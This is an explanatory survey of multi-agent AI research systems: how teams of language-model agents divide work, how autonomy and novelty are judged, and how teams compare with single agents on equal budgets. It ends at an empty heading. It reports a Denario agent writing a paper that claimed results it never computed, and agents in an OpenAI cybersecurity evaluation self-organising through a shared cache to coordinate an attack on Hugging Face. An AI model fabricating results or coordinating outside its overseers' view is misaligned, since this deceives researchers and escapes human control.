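# Whether teams of AI agents can produce new research and engineering results on their own

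## What counts as a team, a new result and autonomy

A multi-agent research system is a group of AI programs, each built around a language model, that divide scientific or engineering work among themselves. Universities and companies have built them since 2023, and their developers credit them with mathematical proofs, drug candidates, algorithms, software and whole research papers. Some have three or four agents, but OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians were still reviewing the proof when *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) described it.

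People use the terms "team", "new result" and "autonomy" loosely. According to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, conference reviewers accepted three of four papers that "Carl", a system from the company Autoscience Institute, wrote "with varying levels of human input". That could mean anything from naming a topic to repairing the experiments.

### From a language model to a team

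A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is roughly three quarters of a word. An agent is a language model running in a loop where it can use tools, see what they return and decide what to do next. The tools are ordinary software, such as a web search or a program that runs code.

Xu and Borrett (2026), in *Beyond AI as Assistants*, write an agent as a triple, A = (L, C, τ), where L is the language model, C the context (the text the model has in front of it) and τ the tools. At each step t the agent draws its next action from a probability distribution:

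a_t ~ π( · | G, T, C_{t−1})

The distribution depends on the goal G, the available tools T and the context C before the step. Apart from what the model learned in training, nothing else can affect what the agent does next. The context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take into account at once, limits the length of C. A long project soon fills it with logs, failed attempts and partly read papers.

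In a small system from Otsuma Women's University in Japan, described in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an instruction document of about 7,300 words and left it to do a study from start to finish. This research agent looks up recent technologies, writes at least twelve candidate questions, picks one and runs the analysis on a laptop. It has 12 hours to produce a draft paper. Three other agents take part. A critic, running on a different model, receives the five best candidate questions without the research agent's scores and sends back a single critique. A reviewer, running on a model from another company, takes a copy of the draft and its records, re-runs the computations and writes a report. A management agent starts the sessions and passes the review along, but gives no research advice.

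A team is several agents with separate contexts that work on one task and exchange information. The separate contexts matter most. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent made up of a generator, a verifier and a reviser. They observed that a model catches flaws it missed while writing when it checks the work separately from the original reasoning. One possible explanation they suggest is that a long chain of thought lends misleading support to its own conclusion.

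An orchestrator is the agent or program that splits a task, assigns the parts and combines the results, and a sub-agent is an agent that an orchestrator starts to do one part. Fujimura's management agent is at most a minimal orchestrator, since it never divides the research. If the research agent had started a new agent to read the literature and had taken back only a page of findings, the research agent would have been a full orchestrator and the new agent a sub-agent. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way, called SCION. A coordinator keeps the objective, the key decisions and approved summaries. Specialist sub-agents read, reason and compute in their own sessions, and their intermediate work stays there.

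Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation*, call the number of agents a weak descriptor, because a panel of reviewers and a loop that runs experiments can both have five members and almost nothing else in common. In their account, dividing work among agents helps when the division falls at a real bottleneck. Elsewhere, extra agents mostly add places where the parts can fail to fit together.

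### Six steps, and who takes them

Research by people or AI agents has six steps: choosing a question, planning, carrying out the plan, checking the result, judging its worth, and reporting it. Projects go back and forth between these steps. Checking a result is easy to confuse with judging its worth. A reviewer agent can confirm that every number in a paper follows from the data, even if nobody needed the paper's question answered.

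Autonomy is the extent to which agents rather than people take these steps. Fujimura's system and Aletheia divide the steps between agents and people quite differently. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public website listed as open at the time.

| Step | Fujimura's five runs | Aletheia on the Erdős problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a question | A person sets a broad area in one or two sentences; the research agent writes the questions and picks one | Erdős posed the problems; researchers took every one on the open list |
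| Plan | Research agent, with one critique from another model | Aletheia |
| Carry out | Research agent | Aletheia |
| Check | Reviewer agent re-runs the study | Aletheia's verifier, then mathematicians |
| Judge the worth | Research agent scores the questions beforehand; outside AI reviewers rate the papers | Mathematicians |
| Report | Research agent writes the paper; Fujimura releases every run | Mathematicians sort and write up the results |

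Fujimura's column shows almost no human involvement, which is accurate for the runs themselves. The records contain no research advice, only fixed messages to resume work or relay the review. But a good deal of human judgment went into the instructions beforehand. Fujimura had revised them over 13 development runs, and they include some 2,400 words on how to find a good question. AI reviewers, which read only the papers, judged them to be at or near the level of a workshop (a small specialist meeting with lighter review than a main conference).

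Surveys tend to reduce autonomy to a single number, like the levels for self-driving cars. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses six levels. At level 0 the AI is an ordinary computing tool; at level 3 it selects and runs experiments within a question that people have defined; at level 5 it identifies important problems by itself. Levels on different scales are not directly comparable. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, put The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, at level 4 because its results feed back into its next step. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) puts the same system at level 2 because people keep the authority to accept what it produces. Ratings can also differ within one scale. When a second coder re-rated ten systems for Ding and colleagues using only abstracts, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level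 for only half of them.

A single project can also span several levels of autonomy. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), the contributors to a language model for mathematics and web search rated the autonomy of the AI tools they had used to build it. They put running experiments and deployment at level 4 of 5, and the design of the model and its learning algorithm at level 2. A system's level can also change with its settings. The system in *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (2025) has a mode in which scientists approve or revise each new objective and analysis, another in which they comment only on the analysis, and a third in which they do nothing. So it seems better to assess autonomy separately for each of the six steps.

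A system's autonomy also doesn't indicate the quality of its work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy (independence from the user) from capability (performance on tests), but adds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. King makes the same distinction, noting that an important discovery can come from a system at level 3, and trivial or mistaken work from one at level 5.

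### Pipelines and open-ended work

In a pipeline, the designers fix the sequence of research steps in advance. The agents carry out each step but cannot change the sequence. In open-ended work, the agents set their own direction and usually have no agreed score to measure their progress.

Xu and Borrett built one system for tasks with a score and another for tasks without one. CMBEvolve gets a task with an explicit score, detecting simulated maps of the sky that do not match the training data, and searches through variants of a program for one that scores higher, so any improvement can be measured. CosmoEvolve got public data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope but no objective. A lead agent chose among group meetings, individual meetings and task assignments, while "student" agents did the analysis and could start sub-agents of their own. The agents reported patterns that depended on which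 frequency channels were compared and at what angular scale. Xu and Borrett advise much caution about these patterns, because the telescope team's official analysis rests on extensive tests and modelling that the agents did not attempt. Without a score, judging the results took people who knew the instrument. Xu and Borrett thank members of the telescope team for pointing out an "unfortunate framing" of the agents' results in the first version of the paper.

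Whether a system follows a fixed procedure is separate from whether it has a fixed score. CMBEvolve has a score but chooses how to improve it. A paper-writing pipeline has set stages but no good measure of whether the paper is worth reading. Fujimura's system is somewhere in between. Its instructions prescribe how to generate and screen questions, but nothing enforces them, and the agent chooses the topic.

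### Three senses of "new"

A result is new to the system if the agents worked it out rather than looking it up. It is new to the literature if nobody had published it before. It is new and important if specialists in the field also care about it.

Aletheia's run on the Erdős problems shows how quickly the count of new results falls as the definition gets stricter. The agent returned candidate answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians could definitively grade 200 of them and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the question Erdős had evidently meant. For five of the 13, Aletheia had found a solution already in print, which is useful but not new in any sense. For another four, it produced its own solution, but people then found an earlier one. One of these four problems, posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese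 olympiad team. Another was answered by an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't notice that they had solved an Erdős problem. The remaining four results appear new to the literature, though two of them cover only part of a problem. The experts whom Feng and colleagues consulted judged that none of the four amounts to a research paper.

Each sense of "new" is hard to establish. The team searched Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the solutions it rediscovered, but a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without leaving any trace in the logs. The team also calls its own classification of results as new to the literature an upper bound. A problem is often listed as open only because nobody has found the paper that solves it. For example, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) includes published solutions to ten Erdős problems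 that the website had not marked as known. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cites a community wiki that tracks AI work on these problems. The wiki lists 57 problems with no significant human involvement and no comparable earlier literature, and 24 where somebody found such literature afterwards.

Proof assistants are programs, such as Lean, that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. They can show that a result is correct, but not that it is new. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) considers counting a theorem as new if Lean's main library lacks it. That test would wrongly count as new both trivial statements that nobody bothered to add and theorems that exist only in ordinary papers.

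Novelty and autonomy are also hard to judge separately. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) presents that problem as the first on the list that AI solved autonomously with no earlier solution found. This description was debated at first. The website's statement of the problem was vague, and for a while people believed that the AI had built on a human observation, which would have disqualified the result. The mathematician Terence Tao vouched for its autonomy, and a contributor with a record of finding earlier solutions looked for one and found none. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (April 2026), which predates the large proofs announced that August and September, still held that there was no generally accepted case of AI making a mathematical discovery on its own outside narrow computational searches. Part of the disagreement is probably about who chooses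 the question. Erdős posed problem 728, but on a stricter notion of discovery the AI would pursue what it finds interesting itself, and might produce mathematics that people already know or do not want.

### From role-play to runs that last for days

Machines that do research are older than language models. In the 2000s, the robot scientist Adam formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. Its builders had already designed the model of the organism, the laboratory tests and the range of possible hypotheses.

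Teams of language-model agents appeared in 2023, largely as role-play. In CAMEL, one agent played a user giving instructions and another played the assistant carrying them out. ChatDev and MetaGPT gave their agents the roles of staff at a software company. ChatDev's programmers, reviewers and testers worked through design, coding and testing by talking to one another. In MetaGPT, a product manager, an architect and engineers passed along written documents. A person chose what program to build, and the designers had fixed the roles and the order of work.

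In 2024, The AI Scientist applied the pipeline to research, going from an idea to a finished paper using code templates written by people. Its 2025 successor did not need them. Other systems, such as Co-Scientist and Robin, used teams of agents to work on hypotheses in biology. By March 2026, *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) had described agents that work for hours to days on a plan outlined by a researcher, who still steers the work, verifies it, confirms its originality and decides what merits publication.

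Gusev and Bernal Neira went further that summer. They had spent months building tools with approval steps and close supervision, without getting a usable body of results. Then they gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a scope, a folder of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress until stopped. The agents produced results within a day, and within weeks they had produced more than the researchers could review in months. Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that their earlier structure had hindered the work. They may be right, but they did not run a controlled comparison, and most of the output came from the newest models available, which could also explain the improvement. They report no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and most of the rest awaits review.

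### What to ask of each case

Every result in the following chapters raises the same questions, including who chose the problem and who set the procedure, and researchers often publish answers to only some of them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that in 21 a person contributed at one or more points, for instance by supplying a topic, a template or an earlier paper to build on. A person's role in setting the procedure is easy to overlook when the human work went into the instructions before the run began, as with Fujimura.

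It also matters who checked the result, and with what. Beneventano and colleagues distinguish critique from verification. A second agent that reads a draft can make it clearer and better argued, but it cannot tell from the text whether the experiment ran correctly. For that it needs the data, the code or a formal proof. Fujimura's reviewer re-runs the computations, so it does more than critique. Checking for novelty is rarer still, and only nine of the 24 systems had a reported method for it.

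It matters who selected the published results, because readers can't work out a success rate if they see only the successes. The selection method was disclosed for 16 of the 24 systems. The researchers behind the second version of The AI Scientist submitted the outputs they considered most promising. Feng and colleagues say that three of the papers Aletheia contributed to came from a wider testing effort that made no progress on most problems.

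The last question is whether a single agent could have produced the same result. Feng and colleagues gave Deep Think, the reasoning system that Aletheia builds on, the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered. Deep Think lacks Aletheia's separate generator, verifier and reviser. With the same base model and about twice the computing per problem, it solved eight. This is some evidence that dividing the work into roles helps. But the 13 problems were chosen because Aletheia had already solved them, so the test could not reveal any problem that Deep Think solves and Aletheia does not.

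## How a team divides work and shares findings

Aletheia passes one proof between a generator, a verifier and a reviser. A team that surveys a literature or runs a whole study has more to arrange, including which agent does which part, how much each agent sees of the others' work, and who decides that the work is finished.

### Why use more than one agent

The main reason to divide work among agents is that each one has a limited context window. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web with several copies of Claude, the company's language model. The lead agent's window holds 200,000 tokens, about 150,000 words, and the software cuts off anything beyond that. The pages that a sub-agent opens take up none of that space.

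Working in parallel also saves time. On complex questions, running three to five sub-agents at once, each using several tools in parallel, cut research time by up to 90%. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, a team divided the search and found them, while a single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

Separate agents can have different tools, too. In CosmoEvolve, the virtual laboratory that Xu and Borrett built, each agent has its own list of permitted tools and loads the instructions for a skill only when it needs them.

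On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But the team probably used far more tokens. Anthropic says its teams usually use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while a single agent uses about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams and single agents would have to be compared using the same number of tokens to show whether dividing the work itself improves results.

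### A fixed pipeline: Denario

*The Denario project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Bolliet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a description of a dataset or problem into a draft paper. Its modules run in a fixed order and pass their work along as files. The idea module writes an idea, and the methods module uses it and the user's description to write a research plan. The analysis module carries out the plan and saves plots and a results report of about 2,000 words. The paper module writes the draft from these. A review module can then write a referee's report on the draft. The user can replace any of these files with their own.

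A literature module checks the idea for novelty, but no other module reads its report because the designers wanted a person to decide whether the idea is new. This seems wise, since the module classifies an idea as new if repeated searches find nothing relevant.

In the analysis module, a planner proposes steps and a reviewer comments on them, usually once, because more rounds often made the plans overly complex. A control agent then assigns the steps, typically three to eight. An engineer agent writes and runs the code, and a researcher agent interprets the output. The researcher cannot open data files, so the engineer is instructed to print every number the researcher might need. Only the plots and the researcher's report go on to the writing agents, and the instructions include a warning that "everything else will be discarded".

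The analysis stops according to fixed rules, none of which tests whether the result is any good. It ends when the control agent records the last step as complete, or when the code has failed as many times as the user allows. A run also fails if the agents exchange more than 500 messages.

In one test, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues asked Denario to generate structures for cyclic peptides, which are ring-shaped chains of amino acids. After several failed attempts, the system produced a paper that claimed success and included plots. The researchers could not find the claimed solutions, and the code lacked the numerical solver that the method required. They saw this kind of fabrication only once, and they think the writing agent relied on its prior knowledge of the problem instead of the calculations. The division of work probably contributed, because the paper module does not read the code.

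### An orchestrator with sub-agents: Anthropic and OpenAI

The lead agent in Anthropic's system has more freedom than Denario's control agent because it decides how to divide the task. It first writes a plan and saves it outside its context, so that the plan isn't lost if the context overflows. It then starts sub-agents and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. The sub-agents search, assess the results and return their findings. The lead agent combines these findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents or stop. At the end, a citation agent matches the claims to their sources.

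Much depends on how the lead agent briefs its sub-agents. In early versions of Anthropic's system, the lead agent might write only "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early agents also misjudged how much effort a question needed, sometimes starting 50 sub-agents for a simple one. Anthropic's engineers added rules of thumb to the instructions: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four sub-agents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

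The lead agent waits for each batch of sub-agents to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole team. It cannot redirect a sub-agent that is on the wrong track, and the sub-agents cannot warn one another.

OpenAI's multi-agent mode loosens some of these restrictions. The main agent has tools to create, message, wait for and interrupt sub-agents. At first, sub-agents in the coding agent Codex could communicate only with the agent that had started them. According to *Multi-Agent v2 in Codex CLI* (2026), the second version gives every agent an address so agents can message one another. According to an unofficial copy of the tool description on CSDN, a Chinese developer site, a sub-agent has the same tools as the agent that started it, uses the same model by default, and can start sub-agents itself.

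Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) describe in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* how a sub-agent receives a message describing its job and works on the same files as the main agent, so its results do not have to fit into the report it sends back. The main agent can then send it more work. According to OpenAI's guide *Subagents*, Codex waits for all the requested results before it gives a combined answer. In the runs that Lyu and colleagues studied, the main agent decided when the whole task was complete.

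### Shared boards with no one in charge

Agents can also work without an orchestrator. Each one reads a shared board or archive, chooses what to do next and posts what it finds. Computer scientists call this kind of shared workspace a blackboard and have studied it since at least 1980. No agent has the authority to end the work, so it continues until each agent stops on its own or the people running them cut off their computing power.

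Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, argue that populations of AI agents duplicate effort and tend to follow one another. They cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were duplicates. A shared board where agents post results might reduce the duplication, since agents can see what others have tried, but it can also draw everyone to the same lead. Research on how communities learn has found that groups that share every result immediately tend to converge early, sometimes on a wrong answer. A proposed system called MACC would reward agents for reproducing results on a shared board as well as for submitting them, which would give them a reason to check one another's work.

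A population of agents that starts without a leader may develop one. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation turned a shared software cache into a message board and used it to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within days, one agent had taken a key role in assigning tasks, and the agents had invented mailboxes and conventions for vetoes. Asaria and colleagues conclude that large populations will organise themselves whether or not anyone plans it, so designers should choose how they are organised. One incident is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the agents were working on a hacking test, not research.

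### Grants and review: A Society of Researchers

Asaria and colleagues' own design allocates computing time the way a science funder allocates money. Its basic unit is the principal investigator, an agent that belongs to a lab and has a lasting identity, a record of its work and a set risk tolerance. A person called the mayor controls the pool of computing credit and publishes calls for proposals, each with a brief, a budget and a time horizon.

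Every principal investigator in an invited lab receives the call for proposals and returns either a proposal or a written argument against doing the work. Three judge agents score each proposal separately. One assesses whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is worth the risk. The highest-ranked proposals get grants. A funded principal investigator then directs about a hundred agents in a pipeline and returns a report that gives the source of every number. The grant caps the project's spending, and a reasoned decision to stop early also counts as a result.

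The running version, Research City, has some ten thousand agents by its builders' count, though only a few hundred are principal investigators. They have submitted about 150 proposals, of which a few tens became projects. The mayor asked only for better pretraining of language models (initial training on large amounts of text). The labs converged on growing a model from a smaller trained one instead of starting from scratch. One lab measured a small gain but could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the budget. Another lab then proposed to rebuild the experiment with that computing included. It reported that the grown model needed about 30% less computing than a model trained from scratch to reach the same quality.

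Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, because the results of three runs repeated from scratch differed by only about a hundredth as much. But other labs that tested the claim did not all reach the same answer, and nobody outside has reviewed the papers. The mayor's role also complicates the claim of autonomy. The mayor assigned no tasks but wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers, thereby deciding which of their open questions to fund next.

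Asaria and colleagues suspect that an orchestrator would have had to know in advance that the accounting was the problem. They have not yet compared the society with an orchestrator or a leaderless population given equal computing power. The design also has drawbacks. One small call for proposals drew nearly a hundred, since writing one takes an agent very little effort. In one project, an agent looked through the jobs on the shared computers, mistook another lab's experiment for its own earlier work and cited that experiment's measurements.

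### What a short summary leaves out

Suppose eight sub-agents each read 200,000 tokens and return a 2,000-token summary. Together they read 1.6 million tokens, eight times what the lead agent's window could hold. The summaries total 16,000 tokens, which fill 8% of the lead agent's window and leave plenty of room for reasoning, but amount to only 1% of what the team read. If the lead agent condenses them into a 2,000-token answer, the user gets one token for every 800 the team read.

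Most of the missing 99% is irrelevant pages, repetition and dead ends. But each sub-agent has to decide what matters before it knows what the others have found. Suppose one reads that a laboratory froze its samples, and another reads in a different paper that freezing destroys the protein being studied. Each detail looks minor by itself. The lead agent needs both to see the problem, but if each independently has a one in ten chance of getting into a summary, both reach it only one time in a hundred.

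Caveats can disappear when findings are handed over repeatedly. If a caveat had, hypothetically, an 80% chance of surviving each hand-over, it would survive three with a probability of 0.8³, or about 51%. Denario has a similar series of hand-overs, from the engineer's printed output to the researcher's report and then to the paper.

Anthropic compares the problem to the children's game of telephone. It recommends that sub-agents save their full work as files and send the lead agent only a reference, so that the lead agent can open the original. This works well for code, data and reports, but in the example of the frozen samples it would help only if the lead agent had some reason to open the file.

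Discarding material can also help, because models tend to make worse decisions as their context fills up, an effect known as context rot. Lyu and colleagues tested this on three hard programming tasks with two generations of OpenAI models. They compared an agent that continued its long conversation with a chain of new sessions that took over the code but started with an empty conversation. The new sessions made faster early progress in every comparison, which suggests keeping what an agent has produced and discarding the conversation that led to it. The experiment does not show that a summary would have been enough, because the new sessions had the complete code to work from.

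### Cognition's case against splitting the work

A day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, advised against building such teams in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). He imagines two sub-agents making a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one building the background and the other the bird. Each knows only its own part of the task, so the first builds scenery that belongs in Super Mario and the second builds a bird that moves wrongly.

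A better brief would help, and Yan recommends giving every agent the full record of what the others have done. But he argues that this isn't enough, because two agents working in parallel can't see what the other is deciding. The bird and the background may still clash in style. Every action involves small unwritten decisions, and somebody has to reconcile them later. Yan therefore prefers a single agent that works through the task in order. For very long tasks he adds a model that condenses the history, but he admits this is hard to get right, so his alternative doesn't avoid the problem of summaries either.

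Sharing full records also defeats the purpose of separate contexts. The eight sub-agents above would produce at least 1.6 million tokens of records, more than any one of them could read. Splitting a task therefore makes more sense when its parts have little effect on one another, as with two lists of board members, than when they have to fit together, as with a bird and a background.

The two companies disagreed less on this than their titles suggest. Anthropic accepted that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, made a similar distinction in its reply, arguing that reading is easier to divide than writing, according to Plushcap's summary. The programmer Simon Willison had doubted that using several agents was worth the complication, but he wrote that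 Anthropic's description had changed his mind (Willison, 2025).

But besides reading, an analyst makes choices that others may not notice, such as which data to exclude. In Research City, one lab reported that the same kind of result led to two different conclusions about computing cost, depending on the accounting method. The conflict is similar to Yan's example of the bird and background. Because the labs published separate papers, the conflict was visible and another lab could propose to settle it. A coordinator that merged their findings into one summary might have hidden it.

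By April 2026 Cognition was using teams itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports success with a narrower design in which one agent does all the writing while others review or advise. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among child agents and combines their work, which goes somewhat beyond the single-writer design. Getting managers to work took more effort than expected. They gave overly detailed orders about code they did not know well, and assumed that the child agents could see the same information they could. Yan still regards swarms of freely negotiating agents as mostly a distraction. He is describing his own company's product, and does not compare it with a single agent.

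Lyu and colleagues provide some independent evidence. On randomly drawn programming tasks, sub-agents raised the share of tests passed by only about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. However, the teams wrote more modular code, with more files and shorter functions. Giving each agent its own module partly answers Yan, because it limits how many decisions the agents have to share. But when modules depended on one another, dividing them among agents could break the program.

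### What "specialised" means

Developers may describe agents as specialists when only their instructions differ. In an example from OpenAI's programming guide, three agents review the same code change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. A single agent could follow the same three instructions in turn, so calling the agents specialists doesn't alone show that the team has more knowledge or ability than one agent.

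In an experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the benefit of using a team came largely from more checking, which a single agent could also do. The task was to rebuild a database tool, with a working copy of the original available for comparison. A single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, stopped with a program that passed 47% of the hidden tests. With sub-agents, it reached 77%. When the researchers told a single agent to try out every part of the original before writing its own version, it reached 75%. On hard tasks generally, this instruction recovered most of the sub-agents' advantage at a fraction of the cost. With the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent reached 88% on the same task without the instruction, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

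Agents given different instructions may also reach similar judgments. In Research City, the judges of method and of value scored the same proposals, and their average scores were within a point of each other on a 100-point scale, though they may have disagreed about individual proposals. The judge of boldness scored about twelve points lower on average, but Asaria and colleagues cannot yet tell whether this is because few proposals are bold or because that judge is too harsh.

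Different tools or data distinguish agents more substantially, because they let an agent obtain evidence that the others cannot. SCION's specialists all run on the same basic agent software but have different tools and different access to the system's memory. Zheng and colleagues report that SCION outperforms earlier research agents, but that result reflects its planning and memory as well as its specialists. Lyu and colleagues found a hint that access matters. The gain from sub-agents was concentrated on hard tasks when agents could run the original program, but not when they had only a written specification, possibly because the extra agents then had nothing to check their work against. The two sets of tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

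The evidence on mixing different language models is thinner. Denario uses some models for coding and others for criticism, but Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues chose them by trial and error. Cognition tried having its small, fast model SWE-1.5 consult the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Yan says the small model was too weak to do so at the right times or with the right questions. Yan reports that pairing Claude with OpenAI's GPT models worked better, and that sending each subtask to the model best at it brought "real gains" in the trickiest cases, but gives no figures. Mixing models may also add less variety than hoped, because even models from different families tend to produce similar output, according to research cited by Asaria and colleagues.

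## Whether a team beats one agent on the same budget

Teams usually use more tokens than single agents, which can improve results by itself, so a fair test gives both the same budget. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), a coordinator and several specialist agents built five small web applications. This team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, the simulated software company from 2023, but used about four times as many tokens. In a separate comparison, the team and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used about the same number of tokens, and the team led by only 85.7% to 82.0%. Claude Code may also be a better program than MetaGPT, so token use may not fully explain why the lead was smaller. With only five applications, a gap of under four points could easily be due to chance.

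An equal budget can mean equal tokens, money or time. Agents working in parallel can finish sooner than one agent that uses the same number of tokens, so a test with equal time tends to favour teams. Parallel work isn't always faster, though. Wu and colleagues' team of agents took 214 seconds per application on average, while Claude Code took 160. Some researchers count only the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, so reading other agents' messages doesn't count towards the budget.

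### What more attempts can buy

Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, and a reliable checker, such as a proof assistant, recognises a success. If n attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.01 and n = 64, this comes to 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%. One agent that starts afresh 64 times has the same chance of success on the same budget, but takes longer. A single attempt 64 times as long would be a better use of the budget if it succeeded more than 47% of the time.

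Attempts by the same model are rarely independent. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The average is still 1%, but 64 attempts solve only about 36% of the problems, and no number of attempts can solve more than half. With a weak checker that accepts 1% of wrong answers, 64 attempts with a 1% chance each yield on average 0.64 correct answers and 0.63 wrong ones that pass, so an accepted answer is about as likely to be wrong as right.

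Many research judgements have no reliable checker, such as how large an effect is or whether a proposal deserves funding. Agents can still average their estimates. If each of n estimates has error variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If each agent scores a proposal out of 100 with a typical error of 10 points, σ² is 100. Averaging the scores of four agents with independent errors would reduce the typical error to 5 points, and averaging 64 would reduce it to 1.25. If the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.5, four agents reduce it to 7.9 and 64 agents only to 7.1. The variance never falls below ρσ², here 50, so the typical error never falls below 7.07 points. The sixty extra agents therefore reduce the error by less than one point. Agents that run on the same model with similar instructions probably share many of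 their errors.

### When dividing the budget should pay

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use the averaging formula, with an added term for distortion in messages, to work out when a team should beat one agent that gets the whole budget. They assume that a single agent's error variance falls in proportion to x^(−β) as its computing x grows. In a hierarchy where each coordinator averages the results of b agents, the variance falls roughly as N^(−t) with the number of agents N, as long as distortion in the messages remains small. Here

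t = −log(ρ + (1 − ρ)/b) / log b

Splitting the budget among a team works better than giving it all to one agent when t is greater than β and the budget is large enough to cover the agents' messages. With groups of ten, t is 1 if the agents' errors are independent, 0.55 if they have a correlation of 0.2, and 0.26 if they have a correlation of 0.5. If β is 0.4, which means that doubling a single agent's computing cuts its error variance by about a quarter, a team should do better than one agent at a correlation of 0.2 and worse at 0.5.

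The coordinator's context window also limits a team. A window of 200,000 tokens can hold at most 100 reports of 2,000 tokens each, and that would leave no room for reasoning. Adding layers of coordinators gets around this limit, but each layer adds messages that can introduce errors.

The "phase transition" of the title concerns yes-or-no questions that agents settle by majority vote at every layer. If the agents are only slightly better than chance, a vote among three of them with independent errors multiplies their advantage by 1.5. When coordinators misread one vote in ten, the multiplier drops to 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and the advantage still grows from layer to layer. When they misread one in five, it drops to 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and further layers bring accuracy closer to chance. Correlated errors reduce the multiplier further. Liu and colleagues tested these boundaries only in simulations built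 on the theory's own assumptions. Real agents also divide up subtasks and look things up, which a model of averaging and voting covers only loosely.

### Five designs on six kinds of task

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every design the same tools and task instructions.

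The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with three working agents. In the independent design, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directs the agents and combines their results. In the decentralised design, the agents discuss the task over three rounds. The hybrid design has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents exchange messages.

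| Kind of task | Single agent's success | Relative change with a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% (independent) to +80.8% (centralised) |
| Web navigation | 31.8% | −35% (independent) to +9.2% (decentralised) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) to +5.6% (decentralised) |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
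| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) to −2.1% (hybrid) |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) to −39.1% (hybrid) |

These changes are relative, so the 9.2% gain in web navigation is a rise from 31.8% to 34.7%. The average change over all tasks and team designs was −0.3%. The command-line and software-fault results are the least certain because each combination was tried on only 20 problems.

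The financial questions divide well because one agent can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can study its operations. A single agent tends to go through the same sources one by one and not very deeply. The planning tasks are not as easy to share out usefully. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third do the only work that was necessary.

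Kim and colleagues report that they matched the budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but their other figures suggest that the teams still used more tokens. A single agent could take at most 10 steps on a task. Three agents in a discussion could take 27 between them, and the agents under an orchestrator could take 45. Centralised teams and single agents had almost the same overall success rate, 46.3% and 46.6%, but the single agents had about three times as many successes per token. The teams' losses in planning are convincing because they lost despite apparently using more tokens. The extra tokens may account for some of their gain in finance.

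### The 45% threshold

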